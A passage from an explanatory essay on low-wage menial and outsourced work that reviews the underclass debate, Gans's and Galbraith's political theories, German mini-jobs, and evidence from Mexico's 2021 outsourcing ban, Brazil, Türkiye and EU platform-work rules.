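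*Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States* (Chetty, Hendren and colleagues, 2020) found that 10.6 percent of white children from the poorest fifth of families reached the richest fifth as adults, compared with 2.5 percent of Black children. Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys even when their parents had the same income and lived in the same neighbourhood.

If an underclass means families who stay at the bottom for generations, most immigrant cleaners in America don't fit the description well. Part of the Black population fits it better, but many people in that group have no job, menial or otherwise.

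### Wilson and Murray

Americans argued for years about that second group. By the early 1980s, many poor Black neighbourhoods had far more jobless men and single mothers than twenty years before. Charles Murray blamed welfare, while William Julius Wilson blamed the loss of jobs.

Murray made his argument in *Losing Ground* (1984) through an imaginary couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are young, poor, unmarried and expecting a child. In 1960 welfare paid little, and Phyllis would have lost it if Harold had lived with her, so he took an unpleasant minimum-wage job and they married. In 1970 benefits were higher and the rule about living together had gone, so the same couple were better off if they stayed single, Phyllis claimed welfare and Harold worked only now and then. Each decision made sense at the time, but in the 1970 case Harold never built up the record of steady work that might have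 led to a better job.

In *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987), Wilson argued that men without much schooling lost the best jobs they could get when factories closed or moved away. Middle-class Black families were leaving the same neighbourhoods, so the people who remained had fewer neighbours who could tell them about job openings. Women had fewer employed men to marry. Wilson thought behaviour had changed in response to joblessness.

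The timing is evidence against Murray's theory. As David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers pointed out, the real value of American cash welfare fell from the early 1970s onwards, yet single parenthood kept rising. Murray's defenders can answer that habits outlast the incentives that formed them, though this makes the theory harder to test. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson have since found evidence for Wilson's order of events. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), they found that where Chinese imports destroyed more factory jobs held by men, fewer young people married and more children lived with a single parent.

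Wilson's account is also incomplete, because immigrants with little schooling found jobs in the same cities. Employers whom Wilson's team interviewed in Chicago often said they would rather hire immigrants than Black men from the inner city, which suggests that discrimination caused some of the joblessness Wilson attributed to factory closures. Darity (1995), in *The Undesirables, America's Underclass in the Managerial Age*, was less concerned with opening up particular jobs than with whether Black Americans would have any significant part in the country's future economy.

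Murray was right that incentives affect whether people take bad jobs. After Congress put time limits and work requirements on welfare in 1996, many more single mothers went to work, large numbers of them in low-paid services. An economic boom and larger tax credits for low earners also helped. The reform moved people from the excluded underclass to the working one, but its effect on employment doesn't explain why cleaning jobs paid so little.

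### The job that stays behind

Suppose two office towers each have 100 badly paid night cleaners. In the first, 20 cleaners leave for better jobs every year and the contractor replaces them. In the second, nobody leaves. After ten years, 200 people have moved on from the first tower. Both towers still have 100 cleaners on any given night, but cleaning is a stage of life in the first and a lasting class position in the second.

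Figures on individual mobility show how often people leave bad jobs, but finding out whether the number of bad jobs is shrinking requires counting the jobs. *Measuring the scale and nature of labour market non compliance*, a study published by the British government, estimates that precarious workers made up between 10 and 11.7 percent of Britain's workforce throughout 2009 to 2022. The share barely changed even though millions of people changed jobs in those years.

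The mix of people in insecure jobs did change. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, uses a different definition and estimates that 10.7 percent of the workforce was in insecure work in 2011 and 11.7 percent in 2024. Among Black and minority ethnic workers, the share rose from 12.2 to 16.3 percent. Neither series proves that these jobs would exist regardless of who was available to fill them, because the total could also stay steady if there were a steady supply of people who can't get other work.

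## Which political choices keep the arrangement in place?

A contractor can keep filling badly paid jobs only while enough people have no better way to earn a living. Governments affect how many such people there are by deciding what support people get if they refuse a bad job, which workers the minimum wage covers and whether migrants may change employers. It is much harder to show that governments make these decisions in order to keep menial labour cheap.

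### The uses of poverty

The sociologist Herbert Gans thought that poverty lasts partly because it is useful to people who aren't poor. *The Uses of Poverty* (Gans, 1971) lists thirteen uses, and *The Positive Functions of Poverty* (Gans, 1972) lists fifteen. The first is getting "dirty work" done, meaning jobs that are dirty, dangerous, temporary or undignified. A society can fill these jobs by raising pay or by leaving them to people with no other choice, and Gans thought America did the second. Poverty also gave affluent women time for careers, because they could hire domestic workers cheaply, and it provided jobs for the social scientists who studied it.

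Gans thought poverty was avoidable. Machines could do some of the dirty work, and decent wages would attract people to the rest. But prices would then rise, and he expected affluent people to resist most alternatives to poverty because they would bear the cost. He concluded that poverty would end only if it became too troublesome for the affluent or if the poor gained enough power to change the system.

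To explain poverty by the benefits it brings to others, we need to show how those benefits keep it going. Restaurants may gain from low-paid kitchen porters without being the reason the porters are poor, just as locksmiths benefit from burglary without causing it. The philosopher Jon Elster pressed this objection against functional explanations in general in the 1980s. One possible mechanism is that employers lobby against welfare payments that let people turn down bad jobs. If so, their opposition should be strongest where they depend on cheap labour, and it should weaken when they stop needing it.

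Gans's only evidence of this kind was that some Southern states had stopped welfare payments in the summer, when farmers needed field hands. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie later provided better evidence in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999). While planters needed people to pick cotton by hand, Southern members of Congress blocked or weakened federal programmes that would have made farm workers less dependent on the planters. Much of this opposition faded as mechanical pickers spread in the 1950s and 1960s, but the civil rights movement was changing Southern politics in the same years, so mechanisation may not be the whole reason. Unlike people who eat in restaurants, the planters were also a small, well-organised group with unusual influence in Congress.

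### The contented majority

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that ordinary voters could have a similar effect without organising. In *The Culture of Contentment* (1992), he used "functional underclass" for the people who do the jobs everyone else avoids, such as cleaning streets and collecting rubbish. Carlson, in *J K Galbraith and Inequality*, compares them to Marx's reserve army. Galbraith believed that comfortable Americans, once a small minority, had become a majority of those who voted, though not of all citizens. Their taxes paid for public housing and welfare that mostly went to others, so they voted for lower taxes. In his article *The tyranny of the contented*, he argued that Ronald Reagan and George Bush had only done what these voters wanted.

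Suppose a town has 100 cleaners and 1,000 people who pay for cleaning, and each cleaner works 1,000 hours a year. A raise of $5 an hour would give each cleaner $5,000 a year and cost each customer $500. Each cleaner would gain ten times what each customer would lose, but the customers have ten times as many votes, or twenty times as many if only half of the cleaners vote.

Galbraith had little systematic evidence that people vote this way. Kirkus Reviews noted that he relied largely on anecdotes, and The Texas Observer (1992) suggested that resignation might explain American politics better than contentment. He also read too much into the immigration law of 1990. He described its larger purpose as recruiting people for the work of the underclass, in a passage quoted in *John Kenneth Galbraith on Immigration (Pt. 2 of 2)* (2004). But the law mainly expanded work visas for skilled people and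 capped permanent work visas for unskilled people at 10,000 a year, though some of the relatives it admitted probably did take menial jobs.

Voters don't reliably oppose higher pay for menial workers either. In 2020, 61 percent of Florida's voters approved a $15 minimum wage the same day the state voted for Donald Trump. A minimum wage doesn't appear on anyone's tax bill, so Galbraith's theory may explain weak welfare programmes better than low wages.

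### People who can't or don't vote

Gans thought that politicians could often ignore the poor because so few of them voted. In his view, those who did vote had no alternative to the Democratic Party, so the party could concentrate on winning over other people. An essay in The American Prospect argues instead that many poor people don't vote because every candidate more or less accepts the way things are. Both can be true, in which case low turnout and political neglect would reinforce each other.

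Foreign nationals do much of the work at German temp agencies and in hotels and restaurants, but they can't vote in federal elections, even after paying German taxes for twenty years. As a result, the workers with the most direct interest in the rules on agency work have unusually little influence on them.

*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Thomas Fujiwara, 2015) provides good evidence that votes affect government policy. Brazilians used to vote by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and many people with little schooling filled it in wrongly. After electronic machines replaced paper ballots, valid votes rose by roughly a tenth of the electorate. State governments then spent more on public health care, which poorer people relied on most.

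That result concerns health spending, and wages might respond less. Participation also isn't low everywhere among people in insecure work. *Inert and Insignificant?*, a conference paper on such workers, found that in some countries they had as much electoral weight as workers with secure jobs.

### Secure workers and everyone else

Gans and Galbraith contrast the poor with the comfortable, while political scientists who study dualization look at a division among workers, in which laws and agreements treat secure and insecure employees more and more differently. *The Age of Dualization* (2012), edited by Patrick Emmenegger and colleagues, argues that the decline of industry puts pressure on all rich countries but that political decisions determine how unequally workers share the burden.

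Rueda (2005), in *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies*, expected left-wing governments to strengthen job protection but to spend no more than conservative ones on unemployment benefits, training and job schemes. The paper calls people with well-protected jobs insiders, and those who are unemployed or have insecure, badly paid jobs outsiders. Insiders benefit when permanent staff become harder to dismiss. Raising taxes to train the unemployed costs insiders money, and the newly trained may compete for their jobs. Left-wing governments have reason to favour insiders because they are the left's traditional supporters and are more politically active than outsiders.

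Rueda tested this on 16 rich countries between 1973 and 1995, taking account of unemployment, growth, public debt and union strength. Job protection was stronger under left-wing governments, but the party in power made no clear difference to spending on the unemployed. This doesn't prove that parties had no effect on spending, which changed so little from year to year that any effect would be hard to detect. Rueda also cited a 1996 survey in which outsiders were more willing than insiders to pay extra tax for new jobs. But the two groups differed by less than 15 percentage points, so many insiders were willing to pay too.

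### How Germany built a second tier

Germany is the standard example of dualization. *Institutionalizing Dualism* (Palier and Thelen, 2010) traces it to the economic crises of the 1970s and 1980s, when manufacturers retired older workers early and tried to keep their skilled staff. Managers made agreements with works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees. Employees accepted more flexible hours and some pay cuts in return for more job security. To save money elsewhere, manufacturers outsourced cleaning and maintenance.

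Governments then made it easier to employ people on worse terms but left the protection of permanent staff almost unchanged. In 1972 a firm could use the same agency worker for at most three months. By 1997 the limit was twelve months, and in 2003 the government abolished it.

The political choices are clearest in mini-jobs, which are part-time jobs with low monthly earnings and only partial social insurance. They originally suited students, pensioners and married women who already had insurance through someone else. The worker paid no contributions, and the employer paid a flat tax of 20 percent. As the cost of insuring ordinary employees rose, firms offered more mini-jobs, including to people who had no other insurance.

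Unions in the service industries wanted to limit mini-jobs. Manufacturing unions also disliked them, but mostly because they feared their members' contributions would have to support mini-job workers. In 1999 Gerhard Schröder's government, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, replaced the tax on mini-jobs with an employer's contribution of 22 percent to the social insurance funds. For a job paying €300 a month, the funds got €66. The worker got no unemployment insurance and only a tiny pension entitlement.

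A Social Democratic spokesman said that the reform would raise 10 billion marks and help avoid higher contributions on full-time jobs. Money raised from the work of people with little insurance would thus help pay for the insurance of people with more. Palier and Thelen found that neither the metalworkers' nor the chemical workers' union submitted a position paper on the final bill, and the metalworkers' union welcomed the law after it passed.

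In 2002 the government raised the earnings limit to €400 a month and let people take a mini-job in addition to a regular one. The number of people with only a mini-job grew from about 2 million in 1991 to 4.7 million in 2005, and another 1.7 million had one as a second job. The limit also gave workers a reason not to seek higher pay. Someone could work 50 hours a month at €8 an hour before owing social insurance contributions, but only 40 at €10. A wife insured through her husband might not mind, but a single mother doing the same work needed both the pay and the insurance.

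Palier and Thelen don't think this shows Social Democrats betraying outsiders, as Rueda's theory might suggest. Dualism went further in Germany and France than in the Nordic countries, where social democratic parties are stronger. They put more weight on agreements between managers and employees in leading firms. Eichhorst and Marx (2011), in *Reforming German labour market institutions*, likewise found that the direction of reform depended on economic pressure, not on which parties governed. The German case is therefore good evidence that secure workers kept their protection while other workers' jobs became less secure, but weaker evidence that left-wing parties were responsible.

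*Not So Standard Anymore?* (2014) argues that the reforms' looser rules also helped employment grow and that some insecure jobs led to permanent ones. Mini-jobs seldom led to permanent work, according to Palier and Thelen.

### Why the second tier stopped growing

The German manufacturing unions' support for a national minimum wage suggests that secure workers don't always put themselves first. The unions initially opposed one because they feared it would pull their own wages down and weaken their right to bargain without the state, but by 2006 they had agreed to support it. Agency workers and contractors had begun to compete with their members, but solidarity with low-paid workers seems to have mattered at least as much.

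Some German taxpayers had a reason to support a minimum wage, because the state was topping up low wages with benefits and employers could pay little at public expense. Mabbett argues in *The Minimum Wage in Germany* that concern about this brought the centre-left and centre-right together. The minimum wage began in 2015 at €8.50 an hour, and the government raised it to €12 in 2022.

Eichhorst and Marx (2025), in *The German Labor Market After the Long Boom*, found that low pay and insecure work had stopped spreading and declined somewhat. They attribute part of this to the minimum wage, but more to a long boom that left employers short of workers. Collective agreements covered 68 percent of employees in 2000 but only about half in 2023, so stronger bargaining institutions can't explain the decline.

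Eichhorst and Marx think German labour policy follows the economy. When unemployment is high, voters become harsher towards people without work and governments loosen the rules. When workers are scarce, voters care more about bad jobs. If this is right, dualization can reverse, but people at the bottom get political help mainly when the labour market is already helping them. The second tier of jobs also remains. In 2022 the government tied the earnings limit for mini-jobs to the minimum wage, so that people could keep their mini-jobs without cutting their hours each time the minimum rose.

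Resistance to higher pay at the bottom now comes more from the centre-right than from unions. Before 2015, the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats said that a minimum wage would interfere with bargaining between unions and employers. In *Safeguarding or Sidestepping?*, Cova and Marenco (2026) checked whether these parties supported bargaining in other ways. The parties talked about bargaining much less in parliament once the minimum wage had passed, and they tended to oppose or weaken proposals that would make firms with public contracts follow collective agreements.

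Cova and Marenco point out that these parties do well among small business owners in industries where bargaining is weak. This is the kind of link between benefit and political action that Gans's argument needed. But a politician who believes in free markets would vote the same way, so the study can't fully separate conviction from the wish to please these voters.

### Laws that make labour cheap

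Some labour laws hold down pay for menial work by excluding the people who do it. In the 1930s Congress introduced a national minimum wage and protected workers who joined unions, but it excluded farm and domestic work, the jobs most Black workers in the South held. Sean Farhang and Ira Katznelson, in *The Southern Imposition* (2005), attribute these exclusions largely to Southern Democrats who wanted to preserve the racial order and its cheap labour.

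The same groups were left without old-age pensions, but the historian Larry DeWitt (2010) gives a more ordinary reason: officials doubted they could collect contributions from millions of farms and households. This difficulty doesn't explain why federal law still fails to protect a nanny whose employer fires her for joining a union. Congress extended the minimum wage to some farm workers in 1966 and to most domestic workers in 1974, but it has never given either group this protection.

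Platform companies have fought openly to keep their workers outside employment law. A 2019 California law would have made many drivers and couriers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep these workers self-employed, and 59 percent of voters approved it in 2020. Some drivers supported the measure because they valued choosing their own hours.

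Governments also decide how tightly a visa ties a migrant to one employer. In 2012 the British government stopped migrant domestic workers from changing employers. It restored that right in 2016 after reports of abuse, but the visa still expires after six months. A housekeeper who leaves a violent employer after four months therefore has to find a family willing to hire someone for the remaining two months.

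Outsourced workers can quit, but they may be unable to bargain with the firm that controls their pay. At a Californian recycling plant run by Browning-Ferris, a contractor supplied the people who sorted the waste, and its agreement with Browning-Ferris limited what it could pay them. The bank's contractor in the earlier example had only $1.50 an hour left after paying its cleaners, so it would lose 50 cents an hour if it raised their pay by $2 and the bank didn't pay more. To win that rise, a union would need to bargain with the bank too.

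In 2015 the federal labour board decided that Browning-Ferris was also the sorters' employer and had to bargain with them. The board narrowed its definition of a joint employer in 2020, under Trump, and widened it again in 2023, under Biden. A court in Texas struck down the wider definition the following year. American law also restricts pickets and boycotts against a firm other than the workers' own employer. If self-employed couriers agree among themselves on a minimum price, competition law may treat them as a cartel.

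Exemptions and tied visas can't explain most low pay. A native-born American who cleans offices for a contractor is covered by the minimum wage, has the right to join a union and has no visa to lose, but still earns little. These rules mainly explain why some workers are worse off than that cleaner.

### Bargaining power or technology?

In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame the slow wage growth of most American workers on deliberate policies that gave employers more power. They argue that technology had little to do with it. Two of their main examples are the decline of unions and the erosion of the minimum wage. Unions represented about a quarter of private-sector workers in the early 1970s but about 6 percent in recent years. The federal minimum wage has been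 $7.25 since 2009, roughly half of what it was worth in 1968. Bivens and Zipperer conclude that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

Other economists give more weight to technology and skill. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) that graduates' pay advantage grew after 1980 because the supply of graduates stopped keeping up with demand. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compare groups of workers by education, age, sex and origin. They estimate that 50 to 70 percent of the changes in relative pay since 1980 came from falling wages among groups whose routine tasks machines had taken over.

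The timing of changes in wages helps to separate the effect of computers from that of the minimum wage. In *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008), David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney found that the gap between high and middle wages grew fairly steadily from 1980, while the gap between middle and low wages widened sharply in the early 1980s and then stopped growing. The steady spread of computers fits the growth of the upper gap but not the pattern in the lower one. The federal minimum wage fits the lower gap much better, because Congress left it at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by nearly half. The freeze was probably not the only cause, since a deep recession also hurt low-paid workers early in the decade.

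Comparisons between countries also support bargaining power as an explanation of pay at the bottom. Danish firms have much the same computers as American ones, yet in the 2010s fewer than one in ten full-time workers in Denmark earned less than two thirds of the median wage, compared with about one in four in the United States. Collective agreements cover most Danish workers. Skills are also more equal in Denmark, which probably explains part of the difference.

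Technology explains better than policy which jobs exist. Weaker unions would not eliminate clerical jobs while leaving cleaning jobs in place, or make service work grow fastest in the places that had the most routine jobs in 1980. Technology is therefore the better explanation for why night cleaning still needs a person, though policy better explains what the job pays.

The two causes also affect each other. A firm has more reason to buy machines if a union wins high wages, and the union has less power once the firm can buy them. The cotton pickers are an extreme case. Their labour was so valuable to the planters that Southern politicians fought to keep it cheap, including by opposing welfare. Much of that opposition faded when machines took over the picking, but the pickers could no longer threaten to leave the crop in the field.

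## What happens when the law bans or permits outsourcing?

A change in the law is a useful test of how much technology determines an outsourced worker's position, because the machines stay the same when the law changes. Mexico banned most outsourcing of factory workers in 2021, and in 1993 Brazil's highest labour court ruled that firms could outsource guards, cleaners and other workers outside their main business. Economists have compared the workers and firms that these decisions affected with others that they did not affect.

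### Mexico's ban

Between 2000 and 2021, the share of Mexican manufacturing workers on another firm's payroll rose from 7 to 21 percent. They did the factory's main work on site, but their legal employer was a staffing company. In April 2021 the government banned firms from using staffing companies' workers for core activities and gave factories about three months to hire the workers themselves.

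The ban shows how pay changes when a law removes the contractor but leaves the job and the equipment unchanged. It doesn't show what happens when a factory has to employ its own cleaners, because firms may still outsource specialised services such as cleaning, catering, security and gardening.

*Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026) compares factories that had outsourced at least one worker just before the ban with factories that had outsourced none. In the first group, staffing companies had employed 68.5 percent of the workers on average. By December 2024, the number of outsourced workers in that group had fallen by 88 percent relative to the comparison group, and the factories had hired almost exactly as many people directly.

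| Outcome at factories that had outsourced | Estimated change by 2024 | Range under a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | −0.4% | −15% to +15.6% |
| Total labour cost | −2.5% | −25% to +22% |
| Labour's share of revenue | +3 points | +0.7 to +6 points |
| Pay per worker, including contributions | +16.4% | −6.1% to +39.6% |
| Part from salaries and benefits | +7.1 points | −12 to +27.3 points |
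| Part from social security contributions | +7.4 points | +2.5 to +12.3 points |
| Part from profit-sharing | +3.0 points | −0.7 to +6.8 points |

(The three parts of pay, as printed, add up to slightly more than the total.)

The stricter test allows for the two groups of factories to have diverged without the ban by as much as they ever did before it. Even then, social security contributions and labour's share clearly rose. Total pay may not have risen, and employment could have risen or fallen by 15 percent.

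The markdown also narrowed. Estefan and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the value of an extra worker's output to the wage, and this ratio fell by 26 to 28 log points, depending on the method. Before the ban, an extra worker in Mexican manufacturing typically added output worth about 1.49 times the wage. A fall of 27 log points would bring the ratio to 1.14, so a worker who added 100 pesos of output would be paid 88 pesos instead of 67. The ratio fell most at the factories where it had been highest.

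Workers could earn more without costing the factories more because the ban eliminated most of the fees paid to staffing companies, which in 2019 took 28 of every 100 pesos these factories spent on labour. But the factories may also have lost cash that never appeared in their accounts. According to Estefan and colleagues, some staffing companies issued inflated invoices, evaded tax on them and returned part of the money to the factory in cash. If a factory paid 100 pesos and secretly got 10 back, its true cost was 90, and the ban raised it to 100 without changing the recorded cost.

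In the first version of their study, in 2024, Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues reported that the ban had reduced investment and made factories more likely to close. The 2026 version, with at least one more year of data, finds neither effect. The statistics office replaced much of its annual sample at the end of 2021, so the newer results on investment and closures rest on fewer than half of the original factories. A separate check with census data also found no effect on how many firms opened or closed. The evidence now favours the finding of no damage, but one of the researchers works for the labour ministry, and independent confirmation would help.

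### A tenth of the profits

Mexican firms with annual profits above about $15,000 must share 10 percent of them with their workers, excluding directors and managers. Colonna and Aldeco (2025) show in *Profit-Sharing, Wages, and Worker Compensation* how outsourcing let firms avoid this requirement.

Suppose a factory makes a profit of 40 million pesos and has 200 eligible workers. It owes them 4 million of that, or 20,000 each on average. The owners then set up a second company, which makes no profit, and move all 200 workers to it. The workers now get nothing, because they are entitled only to a share of their own employer's profit. If the owners moved only 199 of them, the factory would still owe the whole 4 million to the one who stayed.

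This explains why about two thirds of the factories that outsourced did so for practically all their workers. A firm that wanted only to avoid paying its cleaners a wage premium, or to have extra hands in busy months, would have kept most of its staff. An earlier draft of *Outsourcing, Labor Regulations and Profit-Sharing* (Colonna and Aldeco, 2024) found that 64 percent of the factories that had outsourced everyone bought the labour from a company in their own corporate group, so the contractor was the workers' employer in little more than name.

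A firm that wanted cheaper labour could also have paid the profit share and let wages lag behind inflation. Colonna and Aldeco estimate that a firm would have to offer roughly three pesos of profit-sharing to attract as many workers as one extra peso of wages would. When they surveyed more than 600 Mexican workers, a fifth had never heard of the benefit. Of those who had, 83 percent had never considered it when choosing their current job. Firms could therefore cut profit-sharing and still find workers without raising wages by the same amount.

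### How much did Mexican workers gain?

Before the ban, factories reported what they paid the staffing company but not how much of it the workers received. Estefan and colleagues had to estimate the workers' share from averages for the staffing industry, so their figure of 16.4 percent depends on an estimated starting point.

They also followed 21,177 workers who moved in groups of at least ten from a service firm to a manufacturer during the transfer period. By 2023 these workers' wages had risen 10.4 percent relative to those of similar people whom manufacturers had employed all along. Most of the gain matched the difference in firm wage premiums between the old and new employers, the reverse of what happened to the German canteen workers. The transferred workers were also less likely to drop out of formal employment.

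But these are the wages that employers registered with the social security authority. Staffing companies often registered people at the minimum wage and paid the rest as bonuses or grocery vouchers, which didn't count. When a factory registered the full amount, the registered wage went up even if the worker took home the same money. The worker would still gain, because Mexican pensions depend on the registered wage, but would have no more to spend that month.

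Colonna and Aldeco found that registered wages fell by about 1.5 percent at factories that had outsourced nearly all their workers, relative to other factories. Wages and profit-sharing together rose by 2.8 percent. *The impact of the outsourcing ban in Mexico on labor market outcomes* (Moreno-Contreras and van Gameren, 2025) found wage gains of about 6 percent for previously outsourced workers. The three studies cover different workers and count different parts of pay, and the largest figure includes contributions that workers receive later as pensions and insurance. Total pay rose in all three, but the gain could be small.

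The ban may have eliminated some jobs at factories that outsourced for practical reasons. Factories that had outsourced only part of their staff tended to do so when business fluctuated, and Colonna and Aldeco found that these factories employed fewer people after the ban. Estefan and colleagues found no clear difference between factories with stable and unstable staffing, so it is uncertain how many jobs, if any, were lost for this reason.

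### Brazil permits outsourcing

Until 1993 Brazilian judges disagreed about who legally employed an outsourced worker. Courts in the south tended to treat the client as the employer, so a bank that used a security company could be held liable for a guard's claims. Courts in most other regions were more tolerant of outsourcing. On 17 December 1993 the Superior Labour Court declared outsourcing legal nationwide for all activities outside a firm's core business.

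Felix and Wong compared guards with workers in less affected occupations, in strict and tolerant regions, before and after the ruling. In the strict regions, contractors' share of guards rose from about 32 percent in 1992 to 55 percent in 1999. In the tolerant regions, it rose from 38 to 53 percent with no sudden change in trend. Technology and business fashion may explain the shared growth, but the gap between the regions closed only after the same law applied in both.

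The ruling also applied to cleaners, but the share of them employed by contractors hardly changed. The old restrictions had been easy to enforce for guards because most had formal jobs and needed a licence, whereas many cleaners worked informally and the courts' views had made less difference to them.

According to *The Displacement Effects of Domestic Outsourcing* (Felix and Wong, 2026), Brazilian firms that outsourced security usually laid off their existing guards rather than transferring them to a contractor, while keeping their other staff. Within five years the displaced guards were as likely to have work as they would otherwise have been, but many had changed occupation and their wages stayed about 12 percent lower. Over a lifetime they lost the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.5 years of their old earnings. The losses fell mainly on guards from high-paying firms, who lost the wage premium those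 firms had paid.

However, in *Domestic Outsourcing and Young-worker Entry into the Formal Sector* (2025), the same researchers found that across the occupation as a whole, the reforms increased formal employment of guards by 4 percent and hiring from unemployment or informal work by 7 percent. Wages for guards of the same age and background did not change.

Both results can be true because most guards never lost a job. An earlier version of the research estimated that 7 to 9 percent did. Suppose 80 of a city's 1,000 guards lose their jobs and then earn 12 percent less. Even if all 80 remain guards, the average wage falls by only about 1 percent, which is too little for most studies to detect. If some become drivers or porters instead, their losses don't appear in guards' average wage at all. Meanwhile, the city has 40 more guards than it would otherwise have had, many of them young people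 in their first formal job.

The young entrants gained most clearly. An employer that needs two guards has little reason to spend much on checking whether an unknown 20-year-old is reliable, and may prefer someone with experience. A contractor that needs 500 can run fitness tests, psychological assessments and group interviews, and keep a reserve of guards to replace anyone who doesn't turn up. Felix and Wong believe this is why contractors could hire people with no work record. They also found that firms that still employed their own guards began hiring younger ones, perhaps because contractors had drawn more capable young people into the occupation.

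Older guards at well-paying firms bore much of the loss, and no rule required anyone to compensate them. The comparison with Mexico suggests that outsourcing does more harm when it lets a firm escape the law. Brazilian contractors and their clients had to follow the same labour regulations, while Mexican staffing companies helped factories avoid profit-sharing and social security. But the Brazilian result comes from a licensed, relatively well-paid occupation, so it can't show that legalising the outsourcing of cleaners would leave their wages unchanged.

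### Bringing cleaners back

Türkiye's ban on public outsourcing is a closer test for menial work because it covered cleaners and guards. Before the ban, some public universities reportedly arranged for outsourced cleaners to be dismissed for the summer and rehired in the autumn to avoid severance pay. In December 2017, six months before a presidential election that many expected to be close, the government announced that outsourced workers on public premises would get permanent public jobs. About 750,000 people got these jobs, and about 275,000 others missed out because they retired, left or failed a security screening.

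Aytun and colleagues found that the gains in pay and job security among people who joined municipally owned companies were largest for low-skilled workers and larger for men than for women. Low-skilled workers at private firms in the most affected areas also got small pay rises. Contractors bore much of the loss. Those that had relied most on public contracts were more likely to close, and the survivors shrank and became less profitable.

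The municipal companies became more productive and more profitable after they employed the workers directly, which is hard to explain if contractors had been providing the same service more efficiently. But municipalities are often the main customers of the companies they own, so the profits depend partly on what the municipality chooses to pay.

An employer can also bring outsourced work in-house without a ban. In 2008 Queen Mary University of London moved its cleaning staff onto its own payroll. Jane Wills and colleagues at the university reported in *The Business Case for the Living Wage* (2009) that jobs and service improved with very little increase in costs. The study covers only one employer, which was assessing its own decision at a time when it wanted to be known for paying a living wage.

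The cost of employing cleaners directly can be modest but is seldom zero, as the bank in the earlier example shows. The bank pays its contractor $16.50 an hour, of which the cleaner gets $15. If the bank hires the cleaners at $15 and can supervise them for $1 an hour, it saves 50 cents an hour. If it restores their old wage of $18, each hour costs $19, which is $2.50 more than the contractor charges. For 30 cleaners each working 2,000 hours a year, that adds $150,000. British universities have another reason to employ cleaners directly, because they usually can't reclaim the value added tax on a contractor's bill and owe none on the wages they pay.

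### Equal pay without a ban

Governments can also let firms keep outsourcing but remove the saving on wages. Under a 2008 European Union directive, agency workers should get at least the basic pay and conditions they would have had if the client had hired them directly for the same job. If a warehouse pays its own packers €16 an hour, the agency can't pay the packers it sends there €13.

The directive lets unions and employers agree on exceptions, and German agencies have used these widely. Since 2017, German agency workers have had a right to equal pay after nine months with the same client, though collective agreements can extend the wait to fifteen months. In Britain, which kept the rules after leaving the EU, the right begins after twelve weeks. A waiting period gives the client a reason to end the assignment just before the higher rate begins, and people on short assignments never get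 that rate.

A contract cleaner usually gets no such right, however long they stay. The directive covers people who work under the client's direction. It applies when an office asks an agency for two cleaners and tells them what to do, but not when the office pays a cleaning company to keep the building clean, because the company directs its own staff. Australia's "same job, same pay" law of 2023 makes a similar distinction between supplying labour and supplying a service.

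Equal pay would be difficult to extend to contract cleaners at a firm that has outsourced all its cleaning, because the firm has no cleaners of its own whose wage could set the standard. Someone would have to decide what the firm would have paid, perhaps from its last in-house pay scale or an industry-wide collective agreement. An equal hourly wage also doesn't prevent a contractor from cutting hours, as the French transfers show.

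### When the platform is the employer

Equal-pay rules for employees don't cover couriers and drivers whom a platform treats as self-employed. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires member states to presume that a platform employs someone if the facts show that it controls their work. The platform can contest this, but it has to prove that it isn't the employer. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that up to 5.5 million people in the EU might be wrongly classified as self-employed.

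Other parts of the directive protect the self-employed too. Platforms may not use software to infer a worker's emotional state, and only a person may decide to close an account. The American Shipt worker whose screenshots contradicted the app's record of late deliveries would have had a right to written reasons and a human review if she had worked in Europe.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. They can decide which facts count as control, so a courier could be an employee in one country and self-employed in the next. It is too early to know how the new laws affect pay, hours or the number of jobs.

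Spain's experience suggests that platforms will look for alternatives to employing their workers directly. In 2021 Spain introduced a presumption that delivery riders are employees, and Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo continued to use self-employed couriers despite large fines and did not agree to employ them until December 2024. Uber Eats bought deliveries from fleet companies, so the riders were employed by a contractor rather than the platform. To cover such arrangements, the EU directive requires that people who work through an intermediary get the same protection as those who work directly for a platform.

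In June 2025 the member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, agreed to prepare a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation. They scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The version they discussed in 2025 covered online tasks as well as rides and deliveries. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and the United States has ratified very few.

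### Rules for work that can move abroad

Mexico's ban worked partly because manufacturers can't easily leave their machines behind. Kenya could ban the outsourcing of data labelling, but most clients have no office in Nairobi that could hire the labellers, and they could buy the same work in Ghana or the Philippines. The finding that employment didn't fall in Mexico is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in Kenya.

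Equal pay wouldn't carry over easily either. A labeller in Nairobi seldom has a colleague on the client's payroll doing the same job in the same city, and paying San Francisco wages would remove the client's main reason for buying the work there. The EU's platform rules apply to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so a rater in Poland who works for an American platform could use them, but one in Egypt who rates search results for European users could not.

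Making the client share responsibility is more promising. Mexico's reform made factories liable along with their contractors for payroll taxes and social security contributions, so a factory could no longer ignore a contractor that didn't pay. A government can impose a similar duty on clients in its own country even when the workers live abroad. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies to identify and prevent serious abuses at their suppliers, including foreign ones. This duty still applies when the client changes contractor, unlike the standards that Sama accepted voluntarily. But it is harder to enforce when the client buys through anonymous middlemen, and it doesn't guarantee good pay.

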